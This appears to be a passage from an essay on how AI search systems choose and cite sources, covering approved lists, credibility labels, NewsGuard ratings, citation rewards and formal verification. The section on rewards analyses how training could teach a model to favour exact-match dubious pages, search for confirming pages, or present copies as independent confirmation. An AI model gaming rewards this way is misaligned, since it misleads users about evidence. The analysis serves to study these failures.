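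A list of approved sites avoids some of this, but only if the system enforces it. When Einarsson and colleagues put a list of trusted sites in a model's instructions, the share of citations to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%. Limiting the model to the service's own archive gave better sources, but reviewers said the model then answered the question only 48.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for web search. The researchers also worry that an approved list gives editorial power to whoever maintains it, and suggest letting users choose which sites a search may draw on.

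In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models documents labelled as high, medium or low credibility, with fake articles mixed in, and asked multiple-choice questions about the news. An ordinary Mistral model scored 0.20 without labels and 0.32 with them, while Llama 2 70B fell from 0.43 to 0.28. A Mistral model they had trained on about 15,000 examples to use the labels scored 0.61.

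All these models are old, and newer ones may need less training to use such labels. Getting the labels is the harder problem. Pan and colleagues knew which articles deserved a low rating because they had made the fake ones themselves, but a search engine that finds the clinic's article has no such information about it.

### Better records and clearer warnings

An AI search system could also follow a page's references back to the primary record, such as a trial report or a legislative vote, and cite that. In the Icelandic study, experts complained in 15 of their 77 comments on flagged web sources that the answer had cited a secondary report when a primary source was available. The system would have to open more pages, which research agents seldom do now. It would also need to check at each step that the source supports the claim, because a content farm can link to a real trial that never measured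 what the article claims.

An agent could keep a log of these steps. *TRACE* (2026) describes one for digital archives that records a reason of up to 120 characters for each document it accepts. However, primary records can be hard to read. A patient may learn more from a pharmacist's explanation than from a table of trial results, so citing both would often be best.

A dated archive copy shows what a page contained on a given day, so readers could still check it after someone edits or deletes the original. Copies from before ChatGPT's release are also very unlikely to be machine-written. But some publishers block archiving, and an old page may be out of date. The articles in the Icelandic service's archive date from 2011 to 2013, and experts flagged them 18 times as outdated.

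When the only available pages are weak, the system could say so. In the Icelandic study, 70% of answers from the closed archive stated that there was not enough information, compared with about 1% of answers from web search. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) similarly argues for showing users when sources conflict. A useful warning would be specific, such as telling users that every page found on a subject traces back to one unknown company. People would probably learn to ignore frequent, vague warnings. A company may also fear that warnings would drive users to a rival whose system always sounds confident.

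### Source ratings inside chatbots

NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, now shows its reliability ratings beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. Users without the extension don't see the ratings. The Russian state news agency TASS, for example, gets 15 out of 100 and a warning to "proceed with maximum caution".

This saves readers from searching for the publisher's name when the source is one of the more than 13,000 news and information sites that the extension covers. But readers can't use a site-wide score to spot an unreviewed article on a well-known site, and a site that opened last month may not have a score. NewsGuard's announcement doesn't include a test of whether the ratings help people judge answers better.

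NewsGuard also has a commercial reason to emphasise the problem. The announcement reports that leading chatbots repeat false claims 28.79% of the time when asked about controversial news topics. The later test that NPR ran with NewsGuard had more reassuring results, but it used different questions.

NewsGuard has since gone further with its own chatbot, which draws on 12,000 publishers that NewsGuard rates as reliable (Stelter, *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem*, CNN). This limit should keep out most content farms, but it also leaves one company to decide which publishers count as reliable.

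### What a reward for support teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *DR Tulu* (2025) and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) both include a reward for citations. The formula in *DEEPRUBRIC* is:

citation reward = 0.6 × support + 0.4 × format

The support score combines citation recall and precision, as judged by a language model. In *DR Tulu*, the format score is the share of cited identifiers that match a retrieved extract.

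Suppose a model writes that patients should leave four hours between nelvaprin and iron. The invented clinic's article contains that exact sentence, so citing it earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. The hospital's page says "several hours", so the judge gives it a support score of 0.5, and citing it earns 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. Training on this reward would teach the model to cite the clinic over the hospital. Because the model also writes the search queries, it could learn to search for pages that match the claim it was already going to make.

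Rewards for correct answers help with part of this. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives its extra reward for well-cited reasoning only when the final answer is right, and *STAMP* (2026) checks answers against both known facts and the cited pages. A model would then gain nothing by repeating a false figure from the clinic. But if the clinic's figure were right, the model would earn the full reward for citing it and would not learn to avoid such sites. *SOAR* (2026) also rewards an agent when its answer matches the source it says it used, which may improve faithfulness but not the choice of source.

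Zhao and colleagues tested a reward for independence and the handling of conflicts. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a fixed set of retrieved pages for each question, and used scores on their six-question test as the only reward. On 512 questions, the average score given by a separate judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19 out of 7.

Much of that gain came from learning to cite at all. The number of answers without a valid citation fell from 186 to 20. Among answers with at least two supporting pages, the share with two separate origins rose only from 57% to 65%. The model couldn't search for better pages, so a system that can might improve more. The researchers didn't test whether the answers became more accurate. The training took about 300,000 calls to the judge.

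Rewarding answers for citing two separate origins can also penalize honesty. If one trial is the only evidence on nelvaprin and iron, no truthful answer can get past the third question, and a model may learn to present copies as confirmation. Developers could reduce this risk by scoring each answer relative to the highest score possible with the retrieved pages.

Debate is a more ambitious idea. One model would defend an answer and its sources, another would attack them, and a person or a third model would pick the winner. Training would reward the attacker for finding out that the clinic doesn't exist, which a support score never does. This seems worth trying, but each answer would take several times as much computation, and the judge might pick the more persuasive model over the correct one. Debate would help least in a data void, where the attacker would find little to use against a false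 page. If both models share a mistake, the attacker may not dispute it.

### Checks that don't depend on authorship

A reader or an AI system can check some claims without knowing who wrote the page. If an article says a short program removes duplicate entries from a list, either can run it on a few lists, in an isolated environment in case the code is harmful. If an article says average rents rose by 12%, an AI system can download the statistics office's table and repeat the calculation.

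Mathematics allows the strictest check. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. Several major proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026 passed this check, and they are no less certain because a machine wrote them. People still have to check that the theorem as written in Lean means the same as the claim in ordinary language.

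Code and data have a similar limit, because repeating a calculation shows that a result follows from the data but not that the data are real. The clinic's owner could use a model to invent measurements for 200 patients that support the four-hour figure, and anyone who repeated the analysis would get the same result.

A proof or program can't settle most everyday questions, such as whether a restaurant is open tonight, what a candidate told voters this morning, or whether iron tablets interfere with a new drug. Someone has to visit, listen or measure, and everyone else has to decide whether to trust that person's account.
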